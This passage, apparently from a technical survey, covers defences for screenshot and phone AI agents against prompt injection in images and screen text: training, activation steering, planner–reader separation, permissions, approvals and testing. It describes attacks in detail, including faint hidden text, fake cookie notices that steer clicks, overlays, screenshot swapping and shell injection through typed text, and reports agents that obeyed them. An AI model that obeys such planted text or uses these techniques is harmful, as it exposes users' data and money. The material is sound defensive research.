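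An attacker with several attempts could regain much of the success lost by putting commands in images instead of text. The researchers prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents and tried the best ones on 60 others. With eight attempts against Qwen, the gap in success between text and images fell from 37 points to 3 for the added-text command, and every reformatting attack succeeded in both forms. Gemini showed a similar pattern for those two commands, but GPT-5-nano remained much harder to attack through images.

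On the original questions, the models answered about as well with images as with text. Some did worse on questions that required evidence from two places. Qwen's score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, dropped from 59 to 37, and GPT-5-nano's dropped from 87 to 77. The other four models' scores changed little.

Adding text recognition to a screenshot agent can make it more likely to follow commands on the page. In a further test on 89 documents, Qwen carried out marker and reformatting commands in 1% of trials with page images. When the researchers replaced the images with text extracted by OCR software, the rate was 42%, despite recognition errors. Extraction restored much of the effect that the commands had lost when shown as images. However, Chen, Tsai and colleagues lowered attack rates by combining extracted text with warnings, so whether extraction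 helps or harms may depend on how the text is labelled.

### Where the model holds the command

To find out how Qwen represents a command internally, Liu and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another:

1. The model processes a document that contains a command.
2. It processes the same document with the command rewritten as a neutral description.
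3. The researchers subtract the second internal state from the first at the positions that hold the command.
4. They add the difference to a neutral run and let the model answer.

If the model now adds the marker, the copied state must have carried the command. This worked for all three kinds of command, in text and in images, though the effect was weaker with images, especially for the marker command. Neither random changes of the same size nor the same change at other positions produced the commanded behaviour.

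Subtracting the difference from a run with a real command stopped the model from carrying out the command. But random changes also stopped some of the image commands, so this result is less convincing evidence about where the command is stored.

In another test, the document contained two random codes, and the command told the model to use one of them. The researchers then copied in the state from a run in which the command named the other code. With text, the model often switched codes. At one layer, it added the other code in 55% of trials, about as often as it added the right code in a comparison run. With images, it never switched when reformatting its answer, and it kept using the original code in 59% of trials.

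This is probably because the vision encoder spreads information about a command across the page, as the attention-blocking test suggested. To check this, Liu and colleagues kept the command's region blocked and replaced the numbers for the rest of the page with those from a page without the command. The model stopped obeying, although the two pages had identical pixels outside the blocked region. When the replacement numbers came from a page that named the other code, the model used that code.

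This isn't a practical defence, because it requires a clean copy of the page, which a defender doesn't normally have.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to follow its user and treat outside material as data, but the harness first has to mark which text is outside material. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate message type for untrusted data and assumes that the software prevents an attacker from breaking out of it. Its training examples contain planted commands, with a good response that follows the user and a bad one that follows the attacker.

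Their work tries to fix an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign. It had attack success rates below 10% against fixed attacks, but more than 95% against the strongest adaptive ones. The researchers trace part of the problem to its training formula, which compares the model under training with the original, undefended model:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P(bad)) − log(P₀(good) / P₀(bad))])

Here P is the probability that the model under training gives a response to the document with the command, and P₀ is the corresponding probability for the original model. The constant β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small.

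Meta-SecAlign calculates P₀ on the document with the command. Suppose the command makes the original model 1,000 times as likely to give the bad response as the good one. A half-trained model that gives both responses equal probability is already a large improvement by this measure. The expression in square brackets is log 1,000, or about 6.9, so the training signal for further improvement is weak.

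SecPO calculates P₀ on the same document without the command. If the original model prefers the good response by 1,000 to 1 on that version, the half-trained model scores −6.9 and the training pressure remains high. The model also trained on stronger attacks, which another AI model found by searching through up to 240 attempts per example.

An adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the defended Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0%. The defended model performed about as well as the original on nine benchmarks of ordinary work.

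These tests mainly used text, but Chen, Peng and colleagues report that the model also resisted adaptive visual injections, which they hadn't designed the training to stop. This suggests a model can apply a rule it learned from typed commands to commands in images. Training with images may still help. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes training vision-language models to rank instructions by source. When a model had to combine a picture with text to recognise a harmful request, training on images or on a mixture of images and text gave the largest gains.

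### Steering the model while it answers

ARGUS changes the model's internal activity while the model generates text, and leaves its weights unchanged. Lu and colleagues recorded the activity of Qwen2-VL-7B when it followed the user and when it followed a command in an image. A simple classifier could distinguish the two cases almost perfectly in most layers.

The classifier multiplies the activity, a, by a list of weights, w, and adds a constant, b. A positive score means that the model is following the injected command. ARGUS then moves the activity in the opposite direction:

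a′ = a − αw, where α = max(0, (w·a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The formula gives the smallest change that lowers the score to −τ, which leaves a safety margin. If the score is already low enough, α is zero and nothing changes. ARGUS also searches for a direction that does little damage to the model's ordinary answers.

The complete system has three stages. An early check looks for signs of an injection, so clean images usually pass without any steering. If it finds any, ARGUS steers the middle layers for every token. A final check replaces the answer with a refusal if the model still seems to be following the injected command.

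| Defence, tested on images | Attack success | Correct answers during attack | Correct answers without attack | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | – |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Image editor that removes the command | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| Training with injected examples | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | None |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

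ARGUS was almost as safe as the image editor and thousands of times faster. Without the final check, 4.3% of attacks succeeded despite the steering.

But the test was fairly easy. Every image had a block of black text on white beside the original picture, and every command asked the model to print a random string. Lu and colleagues report no attacks adapted to ARGUS and no tests with faint text. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses a commercial model through an online service can't add it.

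### How far to rely on training

Training should teach the model to reject a stranger's command whether it is faint or printed in large letters, so the defender doesn't have to estimate what a user can see in a sunny room. It also adds no delay to processing each screenshot and produces no alarms for an operator to review. The SecPO results suggest that a model can become much safer without becoming noticeably less useful.

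But this only lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. Nobody can list all the wordings and layouts an attacker might try, and Meta-SecAlign looked safe until researchers used stronger attacks. SecPO's 8.8% was also measured against the attacks that exist today. The risk from a single web page should be lower, since its author rarely gets 800 attempts, but an attacker could practise on their own copy of the same open model.

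SecPO also assumes that the agent knows which inputs to trust, and it excludes cases in which the agent should follow instructions in the data. A harness can mark the whole screenshot as untrusted, but then the agent has to work out which words on the screen should still affect what it does.

### Text the agent has to heed

Some text should change an agent's behaviour even though the user didn't write it. A robot should leave a toy alone if there is a wet-paint note on it, and a screenshot agent should react if a form shows that the deadline has passed. An agent that ignores all such text is safe from injection but does its job badly.

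In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues call this problem trust-boundary confusion. They tested agents that edited pictures or planned household tasks. Each picture contained either a helpful notice, such as a copyright warning, or a misleading instruction. They counted either kind of text as a successful injection if the agent's plan moved closer to the text than to the user's request. A good agent should therefore have a high injection success rate for helpful text and a low rate for misleading text.

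A filter that removed every instruction or warning did badly with a GPT-4o agent because it reduced the success of helpful text to zero, along with that of misleading text.

The researchers' own defence uses three calls to a model. An observer transcribes all the text and symbols that might matter. A judge compares them with the user's request and decides whether they are helpful or misleading. An executor then makes the plan. The table gives success rates for misleading text, then for helpful text:

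| Model | No defence | Observer only | Observer and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% / 65.0% | 2.4% / 70.7% | 0.7% / 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% / 3.7% | 3.5% / 21.3% | 0.0% / 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% / 45.3% | 36.0% / 52.0% | 0.7% / 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% / 9.3% | 29.1% / 28.3% | 3.3% / 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% / 2.0% | 5.8% / 1.7% | 0.7% / 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% / 5.0% | 6.0% / 0.1% | 2.3% / 91.0% |
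| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 1.7% | 0.0% / 38.0% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 resisted all the misleading text but also ignored nearly all the helpful text. The complete defence greatly improved the balance between resisting misleading text and using helpful text for six of the seven models.

The observer alone made most models easier to mislead. The rate at which Gemini was misled rose from 5.5% to 36.0%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that OCR text restores some of the commands' effect. Chang and colleagues note that text claiming the task is already complete can act as a second injection once the observer has transcribed it.

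The three calls add delay, which could matter for a self-driving car and would add up over a long computer task. The defence was also weak against optimised pixel noise. When the attacker had full access to a Qwen model, the complete system cut the success rate of misleading instructions from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression alone cut it to 4%.

A larger concern is that if the judge classifies the text as helpful, the executor drops the user's request and follows the text. An attacker who writes a convincing safety notice could gain full control of the plan. Chang and colleagues argue that deceiving both the observer and the judge is harder than deceiving one model. However, their tests with written text used fixed types of wording, not an attacker who kept revising a notice to fool the judge.

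A narrower rule may be safer for a screenshot agent. Text on the screen could make the agent stop or ask its user, but couldn't add a new task. A false "out of stock" notice would still waste the user's time, and a false price could lead to a bad purchase.

Smart glasses raise the same problem, because a wearer may need the text on an exit sign. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TaCo-Guard, a filter that tries to remove only dangerous text. OCR software finds the words, and a small language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs anything that scores above 0.7 before the main model receives the picture.

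They tested the filter in July 2026 on 12 models, using printed commands and photographs from smart glasses. Without the filter, Qwen3-VL-235B failed in every trial of three tasks: describing a scene, finding an exit and judging whether the path ahead was safe. With it, the model's failure rates fell to between 12% and 15%. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 trials for each result. Zero failures in 26 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

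Like other filters that rely on OCR, TaCo-Guard may miss faint text. Its scorer also judges the words without the rest of the scene, so an attacker could evade it by writing a false but ordinary-looking sign instead of an obvious command.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a defence inside the vision encoder. It compares the encoder's numbers for the original picture with those for the blurred copy, then moves the ones that differ most towards the copy's values. This could weaken traces of a command that the encoder has spread across the picture. But TaCo-Guard makes the blurred copy, so any text it misses would remain in both versions. In the only task they report, tested on two models, the attack success rates were the same as with TaCo-Guard alone.

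### Separating the reader from the planner

The judge in the defence by Chang and colleagues reads a transcript that may contain the attacker's words. A stricter design keeps all screen content away from the model that chooses the actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such design, CaMeL, to agents that operate a computer.

If the shopping agent described earlier used this system to order a water filter, a planner would receive the user's request but never the screen content. Before the agent started, the planner would write a complete program, with branches for situations that might arise. The program might open the marketplace, search for filters, close a cookie notice if there is one, find a suitable product and add it to the cart.

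Ordinary software then runs the program. When it needs information from the screen, it queries a separate vision-language model, the reader, which can return the coordinates of a button or a description of the page. When the program reaches a branch, another isolated model compares that description with a condition the planner wrote, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns true or false. None of these outputs goes back to the planner.

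Hidden text in a product photo can still mislead the reader, but it can't make the agent forward the user's email, because the program contains no step for doing so. This guarantee, which training can't provide, holds however persuasive the text is and whether or not anyone can see it.

Planning is difficult because the planner has to anticipate everything. In CaMeL's original tests with text-based tools, plans averaged about five tool calls and four branches. The plans for computer tasks averaged 41 calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run didn't use.

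The system still completed many tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Foerster and colleagues report that it retained up to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. Of 109 tasks, apparently those that the unprotected agent had solved, the split system solved 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. The first-attempt result matters more for tasks such as booking a flight, where a user can't let the agent make several bookings and keep the best one.

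The reported improvement of up to 19% for a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, also depends on repeated attempts. The split system solved 77 of 339 tasks within three attempts, compared with about 60 for the unprotected agent, but only 51 on the first attempt. Its token use was moderately higher, at 1.88 times that of the unprotected agent. Fides, a variant that consults the planner after every step but hides the screen content from it, used 29.6 times as many tokens.

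### Where splitting fails

A screenshot agent often needs the pixels to decide where to click, and the effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen. If an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, a program can check the recipient's address. But a click might open a help page or delete a file, and the program has to rely on how the model interprets the screen to determine which.

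Foerster and colleagues call attacks on this weakness branch steering. The attacker deceives the reader so that the program takes a different branch or clicks in the wrong place, without adding an action to the plan. In one test, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. Closing cookie notices is a routine step in many plans, so the program used the reader to locate the notice and clicked on the advertisement, which led to the attacker's website.

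The researchers tried two checks on the reader's answers. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code blocked the attack in simple advertisements, because the code identified them as advertisements, but not in more complex ones. Asking other models to confirm the answer didn't reliably distinguish fake cookie notices from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks, and it raised the total cost to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent. A second attack, which used optimised pixel noise to make the reader give a plausible explanation but the wrong coordinates, evaded both checks.

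Branch steering gives an attacker less freedom than ordinary prompt injection. Diverting a common step such as closing a notice is fairly easy, but redirecting a bank transfer may require several false answers that all fit a plan the attacker has never seen. An attack on the shopping agent would probably lead it to a wrong product or a malicious page. That page could deceive the reader again, and the plan might include a step that enters the user's address or makes a payment.

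The design doesn't suit tasks whose steps are on the screen. If a user asks an agent to follow the repair instructions in a forum post, the planner can't write those steps in advance without reading the post, and then a command hidden there can reach the planner too.

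## Limiting what a deceived agent can do, and testing the whole

None of the filters or training methods described so far stops every injection, so a defender should assume that the agent will sometimes read hidden text and obey it. The damage then depends on what ordinary software outside the model allows the agent to do. An agent with no access to the user's email can't forward it, however convincing the hidden text is.

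### Accounts and permissions

The shopping agent described earlier ran on the user's own desktop, with an open inbox and a saved payment card. Running it in a separate account on the same computer removes most of that access, because the account's browser profile starts without the user's saved passwords or signed-in sessions. The user can sign the agent in to the marketplace only and give it a prepaid card with £30 on it. If hidden text in a product photo deceives the agent, it may buy the wrong filter, but it has no inbox to search and can't spend more than £30.

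Microsoft has begun adding such limits to Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a separate standard account for agents and a contained desktop that limits their view of what the user is doing. The feature was off by default in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) promised that agents would have minimal permissions and reach only the resources a user explicitly grants. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft also says that an agent should never have more permissions than the user who started it. That limit is weak, because most people can empty their own bank account, and an agent with the same permissions could too. It is better to base an agent's permissions on what its task needs.

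A separate desktop also has a drawback, because the user may not be looking at it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens*, tested ByteDance's Doubao Mobile Assistant, which operates apps on a virtual display. A malicious app with overlay and accessibility permissions drew a false loading notice on that display but not on the user's screen, and the assistant clicked the button in it. An operator who isolates an agent should therefore let the user open the agent's display and keep the images the model received.

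The agent also shouldn't be able to change permissions. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that once a malicious app had opened Android's accessibility settings, agents often completed the remaining steps and gave the app access. An app with that access can record what the agent types. Zhang and colleagues tested such an app on five phone frameworks, and it captured a payee's name in all 20 trials on each.

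### Allowed apps and sites

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the harness list the apps each task should need and check which app is in the foreground before and after every action. A list of allowed websites can similarly restrict network traffic. It would have blocked the attack on Comet in which hidden text made the assistant send the user's email address to an outside site.

Such a list doesn't help if an allowed site accepts posts from its users. A deceived shopping agent could paste private data into a product review or a message to a seller. The operator can reduce this risk by letting the agent read the marketplace and place orders but not post or send messages.

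Restrictions can help an attacker if the model has to work out how to comply with them. Qian and colleagues studied an attack in which a malicious app brings another app to the front while the model is still deciding what to do, so that the agent's tap lands in the wrong app. Agents restricted to certain apps treated the unexpected app as an error and went back to the malicious one, which could then repeat the attack. It's safer for the harness to end the run when an app that isn't allowed appears.

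Excluding whole categories of apps prevents more harm but makes the agent less useful. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Doubao refused to transfer money or delete email, and its makers had reduced the number of apps it could operate. That agent cannot help a user with banking.

### Protecting screenshots and output

On the phone frameworks that save screenshots to shared storage, Zhang and colleagues found that the delay between saving and collecting the file ranged from 50 to 500 milliseconds and averaged about 210. The malicious app looked for a new file every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so it could check dozens of times during an average delay. In one demonstration, they also used faint text to show the agent a false status message, which made it wait and extended the delay to several seconds.

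Streaming the screenshot directly to the controlling computer, as MobA does, removes this opportunity. A developer who can't stream it could take several screenshots in quick succession and compare them, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest. This defense is weaker because an attacker who can alter one file may be able to alter them all in the same way.

A secure capture can still be out of date when the agent acts. Qian and colleagues measured average gaps of 4 to 15 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes checking the screen again just before each action. One of its checks cancels the action if more than 0.2% of the pixels (about 4,100 on a 1920 × 1080 display) have changed by more than 20 of 255 grey levels. This can catch a new window or banner, but it misses black text on white at up to 8% opacity,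 which differs from the page by no more than 20 levels. It also misses faint text that was already in the first screenshot, because those pixels haven't changed.

The computer also needs protection from the model's output. To type text on the phone, four of the frameworks inserted the model's words into a command line on the controlling computer. Certain punctuation marks start a new command there, so words the model had copied from the screen could run as commands. In Zhang and colleagues' test, hidden text opened the computer's calculator in all 20 trials on each of the four frameworks, and an attacker could have run a harmful program the same way.

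Developers can prevent this completely by passing the program's name and the text as separate items, so that the computer never interprets the text as a command. The fifth framework, Open-AutoGLM, avoided the problem by encoding the text first. With either fix, a deceived phone agent can still type the attacker's words into a message, but it no longer gives the attacker control of the computer.

The text can also leak on its way to the phone. Open-AutoGLM, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 sent some or all of it as a broadcast that any installed app could receive, and the malicious app captured it in every trial. Developers can address the broadcast to one app or require a permission to receive it.

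Agents that write scripts instead of clicking are harder to protect, because their output is supposed to run as a program. The operator has to limit what the script can reach, for example by running it in a container that doesn't hold the user's files and can connect to only a few sites.

### Confirmation that the model can't skip

Many agents ask the user before a payment or another risky step. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fails if the model decides when to ask, because the model is what the attacker has deceived. If hidden text presents a money transfer as a routine part of opening an account, the model may see no reason to ask. They recommend that the question depend on what the action does, whatever the model makes of the screen. Such a check could work as follows:

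1. The agent requests an action, such as paying £30 to a certain account.
2. A program outside the model compares the request with a fixed list of risky actions, such as payments, messages, deletions and installations, and holds any that match.
3. The program shows the user the amount and recipient from the request itself, not the model's description of it.
4. If the user agrees, the program lets that exact action through once.

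The last step matters because an attacker might otherwise reuse the approval. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026) describes an approval that covers one action with one set of contents, works once and then expires. For example, an approval to pay a shop £30 can't be used to pay someone else.

Step 2 is difficult for a screenshot agent because a click's coordinates don't show what the click will do. Zou and colleagues propose that the operating system hold calls to sensitive functions, such as payments and access to contacts, until it has checked them. But an order inside a shopping app may look like ordinary network traffic to the operating system. In that case the shop or bank has to ask for confirmation, preferably on a device the agent doesn't control.

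An "Are you sure?" box inside an app doesn't count as human approval, because the agent can click it. Qian and colleagues led six agents to a box that asked whether to delete the selected files. When the previous screen had nothing to do with deletion, the agents agreed in 1 of 60 trials. When that screen had included a plausible reason for deleting files, they agreed in 34 of 60.

### Users who approve everything

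Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 1,000 is malicious. On average, the user gets one malicious request every 50 days. By then, many people will probably be approving requests without reading them.

More detail may help if the user reads it. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Android that can show where the data in a request came from, where it is going and what it is for. The paper lists approvals "that users can understand without excessive interruption" as future work. In Ahn and Lee's experiments, the test software supplied the approvals, so the results don't show whether a person would catch a malicious request.

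Zou and colleagues suggest an optional shortcut. Once an action of one type has passed the check, later actions of that type go ahead immediately while the check runs in the background. This saves time, but if a later payment is malicious, the warning arrives after the money has been sent. The shortcut is better suited to actions the user can undo.

An agent with stricter limits elsewhere can ask for approval less often. The shopping agent with a £30 card can search, compare and fill the basket without asking. It needs approval only for the final order, and the request should show the product, price and delivery address. A user who gets one request per purchase is more likely to read it than a user who has just dismissed ten.

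### Operating systems that track where content came from

If the operating system reported which app drew each part of the screen, an agent could treat an unfamiliar app's overlay differently from its user's calendar. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that no platform offered a trustworthy interface for this. Three projects from 2026 address parts of the problem.

Ahn and Lee's prototype, from October, comes closest. They modified Android to record which app supplied the text an agent reads through the accessibility system. If the agent has read anything from an untrusted app in the past 60 seconds, the prototype blocks actions such as sending a message unless the user has confirmed them. In tests with two small models, it blocked all 19 attempts to send a message to the attacker. It also blocked all 20 harmless messages that the test software tried to send after the agent had read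 untrusted content. Because the record lasts 60 seconds, reading text from an untrusted app in one task can cause an action in the next to be blocked.

Such false alarms would be common, because legitimate tasks often need information from outside the user's request. For example, a user may ask an agent to invite "the same participants" as at an earlier meeting, when their names appear only in the calendar. Ahn and Lee examined the sensitive values, such as recipients and amounts, in the correct solutions to AgentDojo's tasks. By their broader definition, 44 of 81 values appeared only in the agent's surroundings. If the system asked for confirmation each time, users would soon get so many questions that they would learn to approve everything.

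Knowing the app isn't always enough, either, because an app can display a web page that contains an advertisement from another site. Android's accessibility data identifies the app but not the site each piece of text came from. Ahn and Lee used a modified browser to add the source site, and in 24 trials the agent never selected content from a forbidden site. But the system can't yet verify that the records come from the real browser, or capture the text and its source in a single step. It also labels accessibility data, not pixels, so supporting agents that read screenshots would take further work.

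Aura, a proposal Zou and colleagues published in February, would replace screenshots with structured data sent by each app. The app would sign the data digitally so that the system could verify where it came from. Faint text in an overlay would then never reach the agent. But a signature proves only which app sent the data, so a marketplace could still sign a list of reviews that includes a malicious one.

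Aura exists only as a simulation with mock app interfaces. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 45 high-risk tasks (4.4%), compared with about 40% for Doubao. With so few tasks, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%. Only ten of the tasks involved injected instructions, and the comparison was between a simulated device and a commercial assistant that has to operate real apps.

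AOHP, released in June, is a working open-source system that protects private data instead of labelling the screen. The agent receives only a placeholder for a card number or home address, so it can't reveal the real value if it is deceived. A trusted part of the system fills in that value after any required approval. The system passed all five of Zhao and colleagues' security checks, but these used a single payment app that the researchers had built and labelled for them. Ordinary apps have no such labels, so the system would have to guess which fields are private.

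### How much protection do several layers give?

Suppose a model reads a piece of hidden text in 95% of cases, obeys it in 10% of those, and the limits outside the model permit the action in 20% of the cases in which it obeys:

0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019

Of 1,000 exposures, the model reads the hidden text in 950 and follows it in 95, and the limits let 19 of those actions through, a harm rate of 1.9%. If exposures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action reaches about 50% after 36 exposures.

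In this calculation, halving the share of actions that the limits permit would prevent nine or ten of the 19 harmful actions. A filter that cut the reading rate from 95% to 90% would prevent only one. Requiring approval from a user who approves 95% of malicious requests would also prevent about one.

The result is correct only if each percentage describes the cases that got past the previous layer. Testers often measure the layers separately and multiply the averages, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the model obeys only the 10% of injections that ask for something ordinary, such as changing a delivery address. The permissions always allow these actions, along with those requested by another 10% of injections, which the model never obeys. The separate averages are still 10% and 20%, but the harm rate is now 9.5%, five times as high.

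Real layers tend to fail together in this way. An attacker who knows the agent can't send email will ask for something it can do. A request that looks routine to the model is more likely to look routine to the user, and if the inspector and the agent use the same model, the same wording may deceive both. Layers that depend on different information are less likely to share a weakness. For example, a £30 card limit works the same way whatever is on the screen.

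### A procedure for testing the whole agent

Because defences interact, a team has to test the agent with all of them in place. The tests should use dummy accounts, invented personal data and payments that move no money.

1. List the entry points, and for each one the worst action the agent could take. Write a program that checks afterwards whether that action happened, for example by looking in the mail server's outbox.
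2. Run every task without an attack to find out how often the agent normally succeeds.
3. Run the same tasks with the different versions of the screen in the table below.
4. Record how far each attack got: whether the text was in the image, whether the model could transcribe it in a separate request, whether the agent attempted the action and whether the action succeeded.
5. Give an attacker, human or automated, a description of the defences and many attempts to revise the text. Then try the best results on tasks the attacker hasn't used.
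6. Score the harm. An agent that puts the wrong item in the basket in 5% of runs may be safer than one that forwards the inbox in 0.5%.
7. Count what the defences cost: tasks the agent no longer completes, approval requests per task and added time.

| Version of the screen | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No added text | How well the agent normally works |
| Harmless faint text | Whether extra text alone disrupts the task |
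| Instruction in solid text | Whether the agent obeys and the limits hold |
| Same instruction in faint text | How much faintness changes the result |

If the agent obeys the solid text but not the faint text, the transcription request in step 4 shows whether it failed to read the faint text. If it obeys both equally, filters that only remove faint text won't help much. The two versions must have the same wording, position and size, or the comparison won't isolate the effect of faintness.

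The number of runs needed depends on the claim the team wants to make. As with the reading tests, claiming with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time takes about 299 independent runs with no successes. If one attack succeeds, the team needs 473 runs in total. A team that stops at 50 would often miss a real problem, since an agent with the 1.9% harm rate calculated above would get through 50 runs without harm 38% of the time.

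The shopping agent's inventory listed seven entry points. Testing all seven to this standard would take 2,093 attacked runs, so a small team might start with reviews, product photos and emails, which strangers can reach most easily. The runs should use different pages, tasks and wording.

### MobileWorldSafety as an example

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) is a test of this kind, with 142 tasks in 13 Android apps, including email, calendar, shopping and social media. In each task, the user asks for something harmless, and the attacker's text is in a message, web page, post, stored file or tool output. A program checks the phone's final state, such as whether the agent sent a file to the attacker. If the outcome is still unclear, a language model reviews the record of the run. The model agreed with a human expert in 70 of 76 such cases.

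The test separates outcomes that a simple success rate would mix together. An agent may carry out at least part of the attack, complete the user's task safely, or avoid the attack but get stuck. It may also fail before it reaches the attacker's text. The researchers leave out this last group when they calculate the attack success rate:

| Agent's model | At least partly attacked | Completed safely | Stuck | Never reached the text | Attack success rate | Attacked, share of all 142 tasks |
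|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 39 | 4 | 12 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64 | 58 | 2 | 18 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58 | 51 | 9 | 24 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 53 | 10 | 22 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 47 | 54 | 5 | 36 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 36 | 42 | 11 | 53 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

The last column, calculated here from the counts, shows why the exclusion matters. MAI-UI-8B never reached the attacker's text in 53 tasks. If those tasks are counted, it seems to resist three quarters of the attacks, but when it did reach the text, the attack worked 40% of the time. Even 40% may understate its vulnerability, because the tasks in which a weak agent reaches the text are probably the easier ones.

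These rates are much higher than the ones developers publish for their newer models. The models in this test are older, and the agents had no safety instructions or approval step. Much of the attackers' text also resembled ordinary app content, which may be harder to reject than an obvious command.

The agent based on Qwen3.5 also completed fewer tasks when the attacker's text was present, 58 of 142 compared with 89 in clean runs, which had no attacks. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, even in clean runs this agent couldn't complete most of the tasks in which it followed the attacker. They suggest that an agent struggling with a task may take a clear instruction on the screen as a shortcut. If so, making an agent better at its job could also make it a little safer. But Gemini 3 Pro, which reached the attacker's text most often, also had the highest attack success rate, so skill alone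 doesn't protect an agent.

The tests of defences show why a team should count completed tasks as well as attacks:

| Defence, with Qwen3.5 | At least partly attacked | Completed safely | Stuck | Never reached the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 58 | 2 | 18 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 47 | 60 | 20 | 15 |
| Warning, injection scanner and check before each action | 45 | 57 | 24 | 16 |

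The warning cut the number of successful attacks by 17, but the agent completed only two more tasks. In most of the cases where the warning prevented an attack, the agent still didn't finish the task. Adding a scanner and a check before each action made almost no further difference, and a change of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The scanner was good at finding direct commands but often missed text that fitted the task.

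The benchmark covers only part of the procedure above. The researchers ran each task once per setting because of the cost. They didn't include overlays, pop-ups or notifications, compare faint and solid versions of the same text, or let an attacker revise the text in response to a defence. The results are strong evidence that ordinary app content can misdirect these agents, but they don't measure how much worse hidden text would be.

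### Signs of a misleading test

A low attack success rate deserves suspicion if the test has any of these features:

- It uses only old attacks. Ahn and Lee marked untrusted content with a label for the model Qwen2.5-7B, and a straightforward injection then failed in all ten trials. Two reworded versions succeeded in all ten.
- It uses only visible text. The result then doesn't show whether the agent's filters can find faint text, or whether users would miss it.
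- It counts broken runs as refusals. In one of Ahn and Lee's tests, Qwen2.5-32B chose the attacker's target in none of 20 trials, but only because it produced an empty plan every time. In a different set-up, it chose the attacker's target in 33 of 40.
- It credits a defence that never had to act. If the model ignores the injection, a permission check has nothing to block. To test the check itself, the team can have a program request the forbidden action directly.
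- It reports no clean runs. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero.
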